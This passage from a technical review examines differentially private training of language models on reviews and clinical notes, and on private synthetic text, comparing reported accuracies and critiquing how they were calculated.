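The discussion so far has assumed that the pretraining text raises no privacy concerns. Tramèr and colleagues object that text can be available on the web and still be harmful to train on. People publish text for a particular purpose, and sometimes others publish it without their knowledge. GPT-2's training text included a long chat log whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it. GPT-2 can also complete a sentence with the real phone number of a man who had included it in a document he sent to the government years earlier. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1, the privacy guarantee would cover the messages but not the phone number. Tramèr and colleagues think calling such a model "privacy-preserving" is misleading and could damage trust in differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in a census.

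Yu and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data may raise privacy concerns, but point out that the pretrained models are already public, so using them again adds no privacy loss. Tramèr and colleagues disagree with a related argument, that whoever first put the text online is to blame for the leak. They compare a model that repeats obscure personal details to a person who collects such details and publishes them in one place, which does harm even if all the details were already public.

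The objection is weaker for a text classifier than for a chatbot, because a classifier that returns only a rating can hardly output a phone number. If the conference publishes only LoRA matrices, it doesn't redistribute the pretrained weights either. But the guarantee still protects only the reviews, and the conference should say so. Tramèr and colleagues would like researchers to pretrain on carefully selected text, or on text whose writers have agreed to this use. Chen and colleagues come closer to this in their language experiments by pretraining on public-domain text, although such text can still contain personal information.

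Tramèr and colleagues also worry that the best pretrained models are too large for ordinary devices, so users of a private classifier may have to send their own documents to a company's servers. They later added that small models have improved considerably. RoBERTa-base runs on a consumer graphics card, so a conference could classify its reviews without sending them to an outside server.

Their third objection is that in many experiments the "private" data comes from the same source as the public data. Every class in the image dataset CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, and many language experiments pretrain on web text and then fine-tune on more of it. High accuracy at a small ε may then show only that the model could already do the task, so the no-private-data baseline is essential. Data that is actually confidential, such as medical records, may look quite different from anything on the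 web. Tramèr and colleagues cite a strong pretrained image model that scored 59.6% on a two-class medical task, barely better than guessing.

The best counter-evidence they mention is a later study that pretrained on general photographs, privately fine-tuned on chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. They note that the study didn't include private training from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the pretraining contributed. It also covers only a few pairs of datasets, none of them text.

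The ICLR reviews are an imperfect test for the same reason. RoBERTa is older than the 2023 reviews, so its training text can't include them, but a recent language model's training text may well include them. Such a model could do well on the test reviews because it has memorised them, and then do worse on reviews from a conference that keeps them secret.

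## Dataset size, number of classes and rare labels

The accuracy lost at a given ε depends heavily on the number of documents, the number of classes and the share of documents in each class. Most of the good results in the previous section come from datasets with at least 67,000 training examples and two or three classes. The ICLR dataset has only 8,396 reviews, spread over 12 subject areas or five ratings, and direct private training on it failed completely.

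### An error bound for convex problems

For simple models, theory describes the effect of dataset size. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of private training as finding parameters close to those that minimise the total error on the training documents. For some models, such as a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, the error is a convex function of the parameters, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. For these models, one can calculate by how much the error after private training exceeds the minimum.

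Suppose that no document's gradient is longer than $C$, so clipping changes nothing, and that the best parameters lie at a distance $R$ from the starting point. Training takes $T$ steps and uses all $n$ documents at every step. A standard result for gradient descent limits the excess error, meaning the error above the minimum, to $RG/\sqrt T$, where $G$ is the root-mean-square length of the gradients that the algorithm follows. With noise on $d$ parameters, $G^2$ is at most $C^2+\sigma^2C^2d/n^2$. On a fixed budget, σ has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so write $\sigma=s\sqrt T$, where $s$ is the noise that a single release would need. The bound becomes

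$$\text{excess error}\;\le\; RC\sqrt{\frac1T+\frac{s^2d}{n^2}}.$$

Taking more steps shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Since $s$ is roughly proportional to 1/ε, what remains is

$$\text{excess error}\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}.$$

Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta proved a bound of this form in 2014 and showed that no private algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

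In this formula, ε and $n$ appear only as a product, so doubling the number of records has the same effect as doubling the budget. The ICLR reviews at ε = 4 have an $\varepsilon n$ of about 33,600, as would a dataset of 1.9 million reviews at ε = 0.017. Privacy also accounts for a smaller share of the error as a dataset grows. The ordinary error from learning on a finite sample shrinks with $\sqrt n$, so four times as many records halve that error but cut the privacy error to a quarter.

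The formula's assumptions don't hold for fine-tuned neural networks, because their error isn't convex and clipping usually distorts their gradients. The factor $\sqrt d$ is especially misleading. It makes the bound 180 times larger for training all of RoBERTa-base's weights than for training only its final layer, yet larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones in the results in the previous section. The formula is more useful as a rough guide to the effects of $n$ and ε.

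### ICLR reviews and Yelp reviews

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with DP-SGD on the ICLR 2023 reviews and on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, each with a star rating (five classes) and a business category (ten classes). They also trained on small samples of both datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training reviews | Task | No privacy | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
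| ICLR | 8,396 | Subject area | 65.1 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| ICLR | 8,396 | Rating | 50.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| ICLR | 2,000 | Subject area | 55.3 | 30.5 | 30.4 | 6.3 |
| ICLR | 2,000 | Rating | 47.8 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Yelp | 1,939,290 | Rating | 76.0 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Yelp | 1,939,290 | Category | 81.6 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Yelp | 5,000 | Rating | 70.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Yelp | 5,000 | Category | 75.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

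On the full set of ICLR reviews, the private classifier scores exactly the majority-class baseline on both tasks at all three privacy budgets, including ε = 4. (The paper's text describes the fall from 65.1% to 30.5% as a loss of rating accuracy, but its results table lists it under subject area.) A classifier that always predicts the most common class gets the same accuracy however badly its training failed, so these figures don't show how close the training came to working.

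With only 2,000 ICLR reviews and ε = 1, accuracy fell below the baseline, to 6.3% for topic and 19.8% for rating. These figures match the shares of test reviews that are about general machine learning and that are rated "accept, good paper". On each task, the noise probably made the classifier give that less common label to every review.

On the full Yelp dataset, private training at ε = 4 lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on rating and 8.8 on category. The 5,000-review sample isolates the effect of size, since the kind of text, the labels and the model stay the same. Without private training, having 388 times fewer reviews lowered rating accuracy by 5.5 points. At ε = 4, it lowered rating accuracy by 22.7 points. The resulting accuracy doesn't change with ε, so this classifier too was probably giving every review the same rating.

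Private training also reduced accuracy more when there were fewer PubMed abstracts to train on. With 75,316 abstracts, a small language model (BERT-small) predicted the next word correctly 47.6% of the time after ordinary training and 34.1% of the time after private training at ε = 4. With 2,000 abstracts, the figures were 34.6% and 1.1%.

The Yelp results also show a weakness of the formula. If noise caused the entire 8.5-point loss at ε = 4 and the loss were proportional to 1/ε, the loss at ε = 1 would be 34 points, but it was 9.2. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from parts of private training that depend little on ε, such as clipping, or from poorly chosen settings.

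The same may be true of the failure on the ICLR reviews. Xie and colleagues list a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00003 for their review classifiers. If the private runs also used these settings, both were lower than Li and colleagues recommend. Learning from these reviews is possible at ε = 4, since a classifier trained on synthetic reviews generated under that budget reached 43.5% on subject area.

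### More classes and fewer documents per class

A dataset of fixed size has fewer documents per class when it has more classes. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on film-review sentences, described earlier, provide a fairly controlled comparison. Private fine-tuning at ε = 2 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with two sentiment classes (SST-2) and by 9.1 points with five (SST-5). The five-class task had more training data in total and the same number of examples per class, but it is also much harder without privacy.

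In Wunderlich, Bernau and colleagues (2021), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Differentially Private Hierarchical Text Classification*, the classes form a tree. A classifier might assign a product first to a department, then to a category and then to a subcategory. They trained three kinds of network privately on three datasets:

| Dataset | Training documents | Classes at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Documents per class at the level with most classes |
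|---|---|---|---|
| BestBuy product descriptions | 41,625 | 19, 164, 612 | about 60 |
| DBPedia (introductions of Wikipedia articles) | 240,942 | 9, 70, 219 | about 1,100 |
| Reuters news articles | 651,585 | 4, 55, 43 | about 11,500 |

Wunderlich and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order; a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words; and BERT. They trained each with noise multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3, which gave ε values from 0.2 to 33,731.

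All three networks lost less accuracy on Reuters than on BestBuy. Wunderlich and colleagues attribute this to Reuters having more training documents and fewer classes, though their experiment can't separate the two effects. The bag-of-words model lost the least accuracy across the datasets. BERT lost the most on BestBuy and DBPedia, the two datasets with fewer documents and more classes. Scores that give partial credit for a correct department or category fell less than plain accuracy, so some errors caused by noise were only at the finer levels.

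The paper mainly concludes that one can fully block a membership inference attack and still lose less than 20% of accuracy. But very weak noise was sometimes enough to block the attack. For the convolutional network on BestBuy, the attack failed even at ε = 33,731, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The reported ε for BERT on Reuters and DBPedia is probably too low, because the program clipped the average gradient of four documents at a time, and one document can change such a clipped average by up to 2$C$ instead of $C$.

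Wunderlich and colleagues also trained BERT on BestBuy without privacy, using samples of different sizes. Accuracy on the 19 departments was 97.2% with 41,625 products, 93.5% with 4,000 and 84.3% with 400. On the 612 subcategories, it was 89.3%, 78.5% and 37.8% for the same sample sizes. Cutting the data about a hundredfold therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 points with 19 classes and 52 points with 612. The noise added for privacy also reduces what a model can learn from each document, so it probably lowers accuracy more on fine-grained labels too.

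The number of classes matters much less when every class has plenty of documents. On the full Yelp dataset, the loss with ten categories was almost the same as with five ratings.

### Why clipping and noise hurt rare classes most

Even with few classes, some may have very few documents. Suppose the conference trains only the final layer of RoBERTa-base on the ICLR ratings, with the settings of the earlier example (σ = 1, 328 steps and batches of 256). Each rating has its own 769 weights in this layer. The training set contains 50 strong rejects, and training uses each of them about ten times. After clipping, every use can move the weights for "strong reject" by at most $C$ (ignoring the learning rate, which affects signal and noise alike). All the strong rejects together can therefore move them by at most 500$C$. Over the whole run, the noise on the same weights has a length of

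$$C\sqrt{328\times 769}\approx 502\,C.$$

The 2,870 reviews rated "marginally above the acceptance threshold" can move the weights for their own class by up to 28,700$C$, and the noise in those weights is also 502$C$ long. As explained earlier, the length of the noise overstates the harm it does. But the noise is equally long for both classes, while the signal is 57 times weaker for strong rejects. In effect, each class has its own $n$ in the formula $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$.

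Clipping further weakens the signal from rare classes, because a model usually makes larger errors on them, and larger errors produce longer gradients, which clipping shortens more. In the earlier example with ten reviews, clipping cut the strong reject's gradient to a tenth of its length.

The usual remedies for class imbalance don't work well in private training. Multiplying the loss on rare classes by a factor such as ten lengthens their gradients, but clipping shortens them again. Duplicating the strong rejects in the dataset strengthens their signal, but it also increases the influence of each one, so the same noise protects those reviews less.

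### What accuracy hides

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that class imbalance harmed rare classes little in ordinary training but considerably in private training. Senge, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2021), in *One size does not fit all*, looked for the same effect in text by testing BERT on seven datasets covering five language tasks, at ε = 1, 2 and 5 with δ = $10^{-5}$. They compared several setups, including freezing BERT, training its last two layers and training nearly all of it, and measured performance with macro-F1.

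Accuracy can make a useless private model look good. In named entity recognition, a model marks each word as part of a name (of a person, place or organisation, for example) or as "outside". An earlier study found almost no loss of accuracy on the news dataset CoNLL'03, even at ε = 0.022. When Senge and colleagues trained a similar model, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, at ε = 1, it marked almost every word as outside. Its accuracy was still 81%, because most words are outside names, but its macro-F1 was only 0.20. On Wikiann, a dataset of Wikipedia text, accuracy was 51%, exactly the share of outside words in the test set, and macro-F1 was 0.10.

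Part-of-speech tagging shows the effect class by class. The model assigns each word one of 17 tags such as noun or verb. The table gives the F1 score for each tag for BERT trained privately at ε = 1 on two English corpora, GUM and EWT. EWT has twice as many training words as GUM.

| Tag | Share of words, GUM | F1, GUM | Share of words, EWT | F1, EWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 17.5% | 0.66 | 17.0% | 0.62 |
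| Punctuation | 13.3% | 0.85 | 11.6% | 0.87 |
| Verb | 10.7% | 0.64 | 11.3% | 0.72 |
| Preposition | 10.0% | 0.73 | 8.6% | 0.80 |
| Determiner | 8.1% | 0.81 | 8.0% | 0.83 |
| Pronoun | 7.4% | 0.65 | 9.1% | 0.72 |
| Proper noun | 6.9% | 0.17 | 6.3% | 0.16 |
| Adjective | 6.8% | 0.13 | 6.1% | 0.03 |
| Auxiliary verb | 4.7% | 0.41 | 6.0% | 0.69 |
| Adverb | 4.1% | 0.00 | 5.2% | 0.10 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 3.2% | 0.06 | 3.3% | 0.02 |
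| Six rarer tags | under 3% each | 0.00 | under 3% each | 0.00 |

In both corpora, every tag with more than 7% of the words scored at least 0.62, and every rarer tag except auxiliary verbs scored below 0.2. The number of examples alone doesn't explain this, because the model almost never recognised adjectives in EWT despite having more than 12,000 of them for training, while 7,600 pronouns were enough in GUM. Some tags are also harder to learn than others, but the results suggest that a class's share of the data matters as well as its number of examples.

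Private models also gave almost every input the same answer on some balanced datasets. On IMDB film reviews, half of them positive, training nearly all of BERT's weights at ε = 1 produced a model that labelled 24,994 of 24,999 test reviews negative. A small network on top of a frozen BERT labelled 86% of reviews correctly at the same budget. In question answering, every private BERT model answered "unanswerable" to almost every question and scored about 0.5 at all three values of ε, because half of the test questions have no answer.

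On SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs, the order was reversed. Training nearly all the weights at ε = 1 gave 77% accuracy, and training only the last two layers gave 35%, about the same as guessing among three classes. Senge and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on local features, which the noise damages, whereas inference requires the whole network. Dataset size could also explain why full training succeeded on SNLI, which has more than ten times as many examples as IMDB. Neither explains why training only the last two layers failed. The Opacus tutorial trained only the top layers of BERT on the same dataset and reached 70.5% at ε = 0.7, so the settings are a more likely cause of the failure.

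Their batches had at most 32 examples, which is very small for private training, and they chose the learning rate at ε = 1 and reused it for the larger budgets. Some of the collapses might therefore disappear with better settings. They also tested a much smaller model, trained to imitate BERT. With private training, it did better than BERT on SNLI, which has three classes, but 14% to 40% worse on the tagging tasks, which have 17.

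### Hospital notes and radiology reports

Hospital notes are sensitive, datasets are often small, and a note can have several labels from a long list, most of them rare. Hospitals use a standard set of diagnostic codes called ICD-9 for billing and statistics. Several researchers have trained private models to assign the 50 most common codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records with the patients' names removed. The usual score is micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all codes before calculating precision and recall, so common codes count most.

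Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, fine-tuned two medical language models, Gatortron and Meditron, on 8,066 hospital admissions. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, used 44,778 notes and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model using LoRA. The table compares the models' micro-F1 scores in percent.

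| Model | Training notes | ε | ε × number of notes | Private | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatortron | 8,066 | 9.97 | 80,000 | 27.2 | 73.6 |
| Meditron | 8,066 | 9.97 | 80,000 | 30.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 44,778 | 2 | 90,000 | 25.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 44,778 | 4 | 179,000 | 27.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 44,778 | 6 | 269,000 | 30.4 | 52.1 |

The Llama model at ε = 2 did about as well as the medical models at ε = 10, which fits the idea that five times as many notes make up for a budget five times smaller. This may be partly a coincidence, since the models differ and Dufour and Duncan cut every note to 512 tokens. Tripling ε raised the score by less than five points and left it more than 20 points below the non-private model's.

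Dadsetan and colleagues report a noise multiplier of 0.05, which by the usual definition would mean a far larger ε than their stated 9.97. A multiplier of about 0.5 would fit their ε, so the printed value may be a misprint.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here as well. Dufour and Duncan's private classifier got 34% of its yes-or-no decisions about codes wrong at ε = 2 and 25% wrong at ε = 6. Judging by how often the codes occur, a classifier that never assigned a code would get at most about 14% wrong, but its micro-F1 would be zero. They gave rare codes more weight in training, but private scores were still generally lower for rarer codes. Frequency was not the only factor. Between no privacy and ε = 6, F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for coronary atherosclerosis, the fourth most common code, and from 0.61 to 0.39 for high blood lipids, a somewhat rarer one.

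Private training can also affect groups of patients unequally. Dadsetan and colleagues found that it increased the gap in recall between male and female patients from 0.4 to 3.6 points with Meditron and from 0.0 to 3.4 points with Gatortron. Its effect on gaps between ethnic groups depended on the model. They also describe an earlier study of medical images and time series, in which the data that most influenced predictions for Black patients came from Black patients in ordinary training but from White patients in private training.

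Private training on radiology reports appears to reduce performance much less. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small language models with private LoRA to detect abnormalities mentioned in the reports. One dataset, MIMIC-CXR, has 20,883 training reports on chest X-rays and 14 labels. They merged each patient's reports into one record, so the guarantee covers the patient, not just a single report. The other, CT-RATE, covers chest CT scans and has 18 labels. The best private weighted F1 was 0.88 on the X-ray reports, compared with 0.90 for LoRA without privacy, and 0.59 on the CT reports, compared with 0.78. The 2026 journal version gives up to 0.89 on the X-ray reports at ε = 10.

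These comparisons understate how much privacy lowers the scores, because LoRA wasn't the best non-private method. Ordinary training of all the weights reached 0.97 on both datasets, about 0.09 above the private models on X-rays and 0.38 above them on CT scans. The datasets have similar numbers of labels (14 and 18), so the number of labels can't explain the difference between them. Higher LoRA ranks, which mean more trainable parameters, improved the scores without privacy but lowered them at ε = 1, consistent with the $\sqrt d$ in the formula.

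The paper's noise formula covers a single release. If the program used it at every step without accounting for composition, the true ε is higher than reported. The labels also came from other language models, so the classifiers learned to imitate those models rather than radiologists.

The metric makes the X-ray result harder to interpret. Weighted F1 averages the scores for "present" and "absent" in proportion to how often each occurs, and most findings are absent from most reports. If a finding occurred in 10% of the reports, a classifier that always answered "absent" would have a weighted F1 of 0.85 and would miss every case.

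## Training on private synthetic text

Each method so far uses the privacy budget to train one classifier. A conference could instead use the budget once to generate artificial reviews that resemble the real ones, and then train classifiers on them in the ordinary way. Researchers call such documents DP synthetic text. Training on them is post-processing, so it needs no clipping, noise or accountant, and the finished classifier has the same ε as the text.

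*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several practical advantages of artificial text. It can train any number of classifiers, including ones too large for private training. Staff can read, filter and label it by hand. The conference can also delete the generator afterwards or restrict access to it, so attackers can't prompt it. These advantages depend on the privacy guarantee, because a generator fine-tuned without noise can reproduce its training documents almost word for word.

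The noise therefore has to be added during generation, to the gradients of a language model, to vote counts, or to averages of embeddings.

### Fine-tuning a language model as the generator

The most direct approach is to fine-tune a language model on the real documents with DP-SGD and let it write new ones. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, did this with GPT-2 models on the 1.9 million Yelp reviews. In front of every review they put a short line with its labels, such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0". With this line, the control code $c$, the model learns the probability of a review $x$ word by word:

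$$P(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c).$$

After private training at ε = 4, the model generated 100,000 reviews, each from a control code that then serves as the review's label. Sampling from the model uses no further privacy budget, however many reviews it generates.

Yue and colleagues used the exact label shares of the real data to decide how many reviews to generate for each label. These shares are private information too. Releasing them with noise would add little to ε, as the example of the rating counts showed, but the reported ε does not include that addition.

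They trained RoBERTa-base on the artificial reviews and tested it on real ones. The table gives accuracy in percent when GPT-2 Large generated the artificial reviews.

| Training data for the classifier | Rating (5 classes) | Category (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million real reviews, no privacy | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| 100,000 artificial reviews, generator trained without privacy | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| 100,000 artificial reviews, ε = 4 | 69.4 | 75.7 |
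| 1.9 million real reviews, direct private training, ε = 4 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| 100,000 real reviews, direct private training, ε = 4 | 66.9 | 75.5 |

The non-private classifier trained on real reviews is less accurate than the one in the Yelp experiments of Xie and colleagues above, probably because Yue and colleagues cut each review to 128 tokens instead of 512. In these experiments, the artificial reviews' imperfect imitation of real ones lowers accuracy more than the noise does. For rating, replacing real reviews with artificial ones lowers accuracy by 2.4 points before any noise is added, and privacy lowers it by another 1.5 points. For category, privacy barely lowers accuracy.

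The same pattern is stronger in a test on a million comments from Microsoft customers, each with three labels to predict. For the two labels with five classes, training on synthetic text at ε = 4 lowered accuracy by 4.8 and 1.1 points. For the label with 45 classes, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 53.6%, and the noise explains only about two of those 18 points. Yue and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the smaller dataset and the large number of classes.

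The noise damages rare content more than common content. Yue and colleagues added invented reviews that mention Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant to the Yelp data, then counted how often the theme appeared in an artificial dataset of about the same size. At ε = 4, adding 100 such reviews produced none in the artificial data, and adding 1,000 produced ten. Adding 10,000 produced 32,271, so a theme in 0.5% of the real reviews appeared in 1.7% of the artificial ones. Without privacy, the generator also exaggerated the theme when it was common, but kept it when it was rare. A peer-review classifier trained on private synthetic text would probably have no examples of an objection that only a handful of reviewers raise.

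Ponomareva and colleagues consider private fine-tuning the best way to generate synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. They estimate that it typically needs at least tens of thousands of records, and there are only 8,396 ICLR reviews. The method is also slow. Xie and colleagues needed 1,764 hours on one graphics processor to privately fine-tune GPT-2 Large on the Yelp reviews.

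### Private Evolution

Private Evolution avoids this training. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses the private documents only to choose among texts the model has already written. Zinan Lin and colleagues developed it for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text. Because it only requires prompting the model and reading its output, it also works with models whose weights are not public, such as GPT-3.5. For the ICLR reviews, it works as follows.

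1. Ask GPT-3.5 for 8,000 reviews. Each prompt names a subject area, a rating and, for variety, a type of writer, such as a postdoctoral researcher or a robotics engineer.
2. Compute an embedding of every real and every artificial review with a small public model.
3. For each real review, find the closest artificial review with the same labels and give it one vote.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every vote count.
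5. Keep the 2,000 artificial reviews with the highest noisy counts.
6. Blank out half of the tokens in each of these and have GPT-3.5 fill the gaps, three times over.
7. Pool the 2,000 reviews with their 6,000 variations and go back to step 2.

After ten rounds, the last 2,000 selected reviews become the training set. The company that runs GPT-3.5 receives only artificial text, never the real reviews.

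Removing one real review changes one count by one in each round, so the sensitivity is 1. Xie and colleagues used σ = 11.6 for ε = 1. Ten rounds at this noise level lose as much privacy as a single release with σ = 11.6/√10 ≈ 3.7, which gives ε = 1 at a δ of about 0.000013. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the language model.

The noise is large compared with the votes, however. In each round, 8,396 votes go to 8,000 candidates, so the average candidate gets about one vote, while the noise added to its count has a standard deviation of 11.6. A candidate without votes has roughly a one-in-four chance of surviving, and one with 20 votes has a chance of about 85%. A single round is therefore a weak filter. The method probably works because real reviews resemble one another, so a few candidates collect many votes, and because the filter runs ten times.

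### Results on the ICLR 2023 reviews

The table shows how accurately RoBERTa-base classified real test reviews after training on different texts. Each artificial set has 2,000 reviews.

| Training data | Subject area | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority-class baseline) | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| Untuned GPT-3.5, no private data | 34.4% | 42.0% |
| Untuned GPT-3.5 plus variations, no private data | 36.4% | 42.0% |
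| GPT-2 Large fine-tuned with DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 38.6% | 32.1% |
| Private Evolution with GPT-2 Large, ε = 1 | 38.1% | 32.0% |
| Private Evolution with Mixtral-8x7B, ε = 1 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Private Evolution with GPT-3.5, ε = 1 | 41.9% | 43.1% |
| Private Evolution with GPT-3.5, no noise | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| 2,000 real reviews, no privacy | 55.3% | 47.8% |
| 8,396 real reviews, no privacy | 65.1% | 50.8% |

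With GPT-3.5 at ε = 1, Private Evolution reaches similar accuracy on the two tasks, 41.9% on subject area and 43.1% on rating, but the private reviews contributed much more to the first. On subject area, the result is 7.5 points above untuned GPT-3.5 and 5.5 points above the version with variations. On rating, it is only 1.1 points higher, which could be chance, since a classifier's accuracy on 2,798 test reviews has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The score at ε = 4 (44.6%) is also higher than the score without noise, which can only be luck.

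Private Evolution recovered about a quarter of the 31 points that the real reviews can add on subject area, but only an eighth of the nine points they can add on rating. GPT-3.5 can already generate realistic favourable reviews, and voting for the synthetic text most similar to the real reviews improved the classifier little.

The generator matters more than the privacy budget. At ε = 1, the classifier learned nothing about ratings from reviews generated by GPT-2 Large, with either method. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large without privacy, training on its text gave 48.3% accuracy on subject area and 42.9% on rating, so the noise had lowered accuracy by about ten points on each task. With Private Evolution and GPT-3.5, the noise lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points and 0.4 points. Even with exact vote counts, however, Private Evolution can only select from what the model proposes,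 and its accuracy on subject area was ten points below that from an equal number of real reviews.

Private Evolution also takes much less computing time than fine-tuning a generator for moderate amounts of text. It took 27 to 139 hours on one graphics processor to generate 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large, depending on the number of variations. The fine-tuned generator produced the same number in seven hours, but training it first took 1,764 hours. Fine-tuning could therefore take less total time for a large enough dataset.

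### Writing towards noisy cluster centres

Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, try to remove the limit on what the model proposes. They release noisy summaries of the real reviews once and steer a language model towards those summaries as it generates text.

The summaries are averages of embeddings. A public model turns each review into a vector of length 1. A private clustering algorithm from Google's differential privacy library then runs separately on each rating, grouping similar vectors and releasing a noisy average for each group, the cluster centre. Pang and colleagues request 100 clusters. Each review has only one rating, so adding or removing it affects only one run, and the total ε equals the ε of a single run. Under the replace-one convention, the new review may have a different rating from the old one, which affects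 two runs and doubles the total ε.

Each cluster must contain enough reviews to keep the privacy noise small relative to the average vector. Suppose the algorithm used its whole budget of ε = 1, at δ = $10^{-6}$, on noise for the sum of the vectors in each cluster. One review changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1, so the noise in each coordinate would need a standard deviation of about 4.2, or 4.2/$n$ after averaging over $n$ reviews. A vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates has a typical coordinate of 0.036. With 75,316 PubMed abstracts in 100 clusters, $n$ is about 750 and the noise is 0.006, which is harmless. With 8,396 reviews divided among five ratings, with 100 clusters for each rating, $n$ is only 17 and the noise is 0.25, seven times the typical coordinate. A small conference would therefore need far fewer clusters.

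To turn a centre back into text, Pang and colleagues use a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, guesses all the words in parallel, blanks out the doubtful ones and guesses again. Over many steps the text becomes complete. Pang and colleagues intervene twice in each step:

- **Choosing the words.** The program draws 640 different ways of filling the blanks and keeps 32, using a score that rewards fluency and variety. Of these, it picks the one whose embedding is closest to the target centre.
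- **Choosing what to blank out again.** The program removes each word in turn and measures how much further the embedding then lies from the target. For word $i$ of a text $x$, with embedding function $E$ and target $E^*$, this is

$$\Delta_i=\|E(x_{\setminus i})-E^*\|-\|E(x)-E^*\|,$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without the word. A large $\Delta_i$ means the word keeps the text close to the target. Half of the new blanks replace the words with the smallest $\Delta_i$, and the other half replace words that the model considers improbable.

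All of this is post-processing, so one set of centres can yield any amount of text without using more of the privacy budget. With the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, increasing the synthetic set from 100 to 2,000 reviews raised macro-F1 from 13.1% to 24.9%.

### Results on the ICLR 2026 reviews

For their main test, Pang and colleagues collected reviews from ICLR 2026, which appeared after all the models involved were released, so none of the models can have memorised them. They compared three generators at ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-6}$, running each with two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They trained RoBERTa-base on 2,000 synthetic reviews to predict the five-class rating. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over four runs.

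| Generator | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Private Evolution, four rounds | 13.3 ± 1.4 | 12.5 ± 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning with DP-SGD and LoRA | 20.1 ± 4.2 | 29.2 ± 3.4 |
| Noisy centres and guided diffusion | 24.9 ± 2.8 | 28.7 ± 2.4 |

The new method clearly beats Private Evolution with both models. Its lead over private fine-tuning is less certain. With LLaDA it leads by 4.7 points, little more than the variation between runs, and with Dream the two methods are level.

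All of these scores are low. A classifier that gives every review the same one of five ratings has a macro-F1 of 9% if 30% of the reviews have that rating and 13% if half do. The classifiers trained on text from Private Evolution may therefore have learned almost nothing. This doesn't contradict the 43.1% accuracy on the 2023 reviews, because Pang and colleagues ran Private Evolution for four rounds instead of ten and used much weaker language models than GPT-3.5. The comparison includes no classifier trained on real 2026 reviews or on text from an unguided model, so it ranks the three generators but doesn't show how much privacy lowered the scores or how much the private reviews raised them.

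The two years' results are also hard to compare, since one set is in accuracy and the other in macro-F1. A side experiment on resistance to poisoned data allows a comparison. Pang and colleagues applied guided diffusion to the ICLR 2023 reviews without adding noise to the centres. Training on the resulting text gave 39.9% accuracy on rating, compared with 47.8% for real reviews. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, untuned GPT-3.5 reached 42.0% on the same dataset without access to any private reviews. Steering the generator works, but a better generator may help more with ratings.

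### Next-word prediction on PubMed

For PubMed, both groups trained BERT-small on the synthetic abstracts and measured its next-word accuracy on real ones. All private results in the table have ε = 1 and δ of about $10^{-6}$.

| Training text | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|
| Private Evolution with LLaDA-8B | 22.2% |
| LLaDA-8B fine-tuned with DP-SGD and LoRA | 25.5% |
| Private Evolution with GPT-2 Large | 27.2% |
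| 75,316 real abstracts, direct private training | 30.4% |
| GPT-2 Large fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 31.1% |
| Untuned GPT-3.5, no private data | 31.9% |
| Private Evolution with GPT-3.5 | 32.4% |
| Noisy centres and guided diffusion with LLaDA-8B | 32.7% |
| Noisy centres and guided diffusion with Dream-7B | 32.9% |
| 2,000 real abstracts, no privacy | 34.6% |
| 75,316 real abstracts, no privacy | 47.6% |

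Ordinary training on all 75,316 real abstracts reaches 47.6%, about 15 points above any of the private methods. Pang and colleagues present 34.6% as the upper bound without privacy, which is within two points of their method's result, but this figure matches Xie and colleagues' result for only 2,000 real abstracts.

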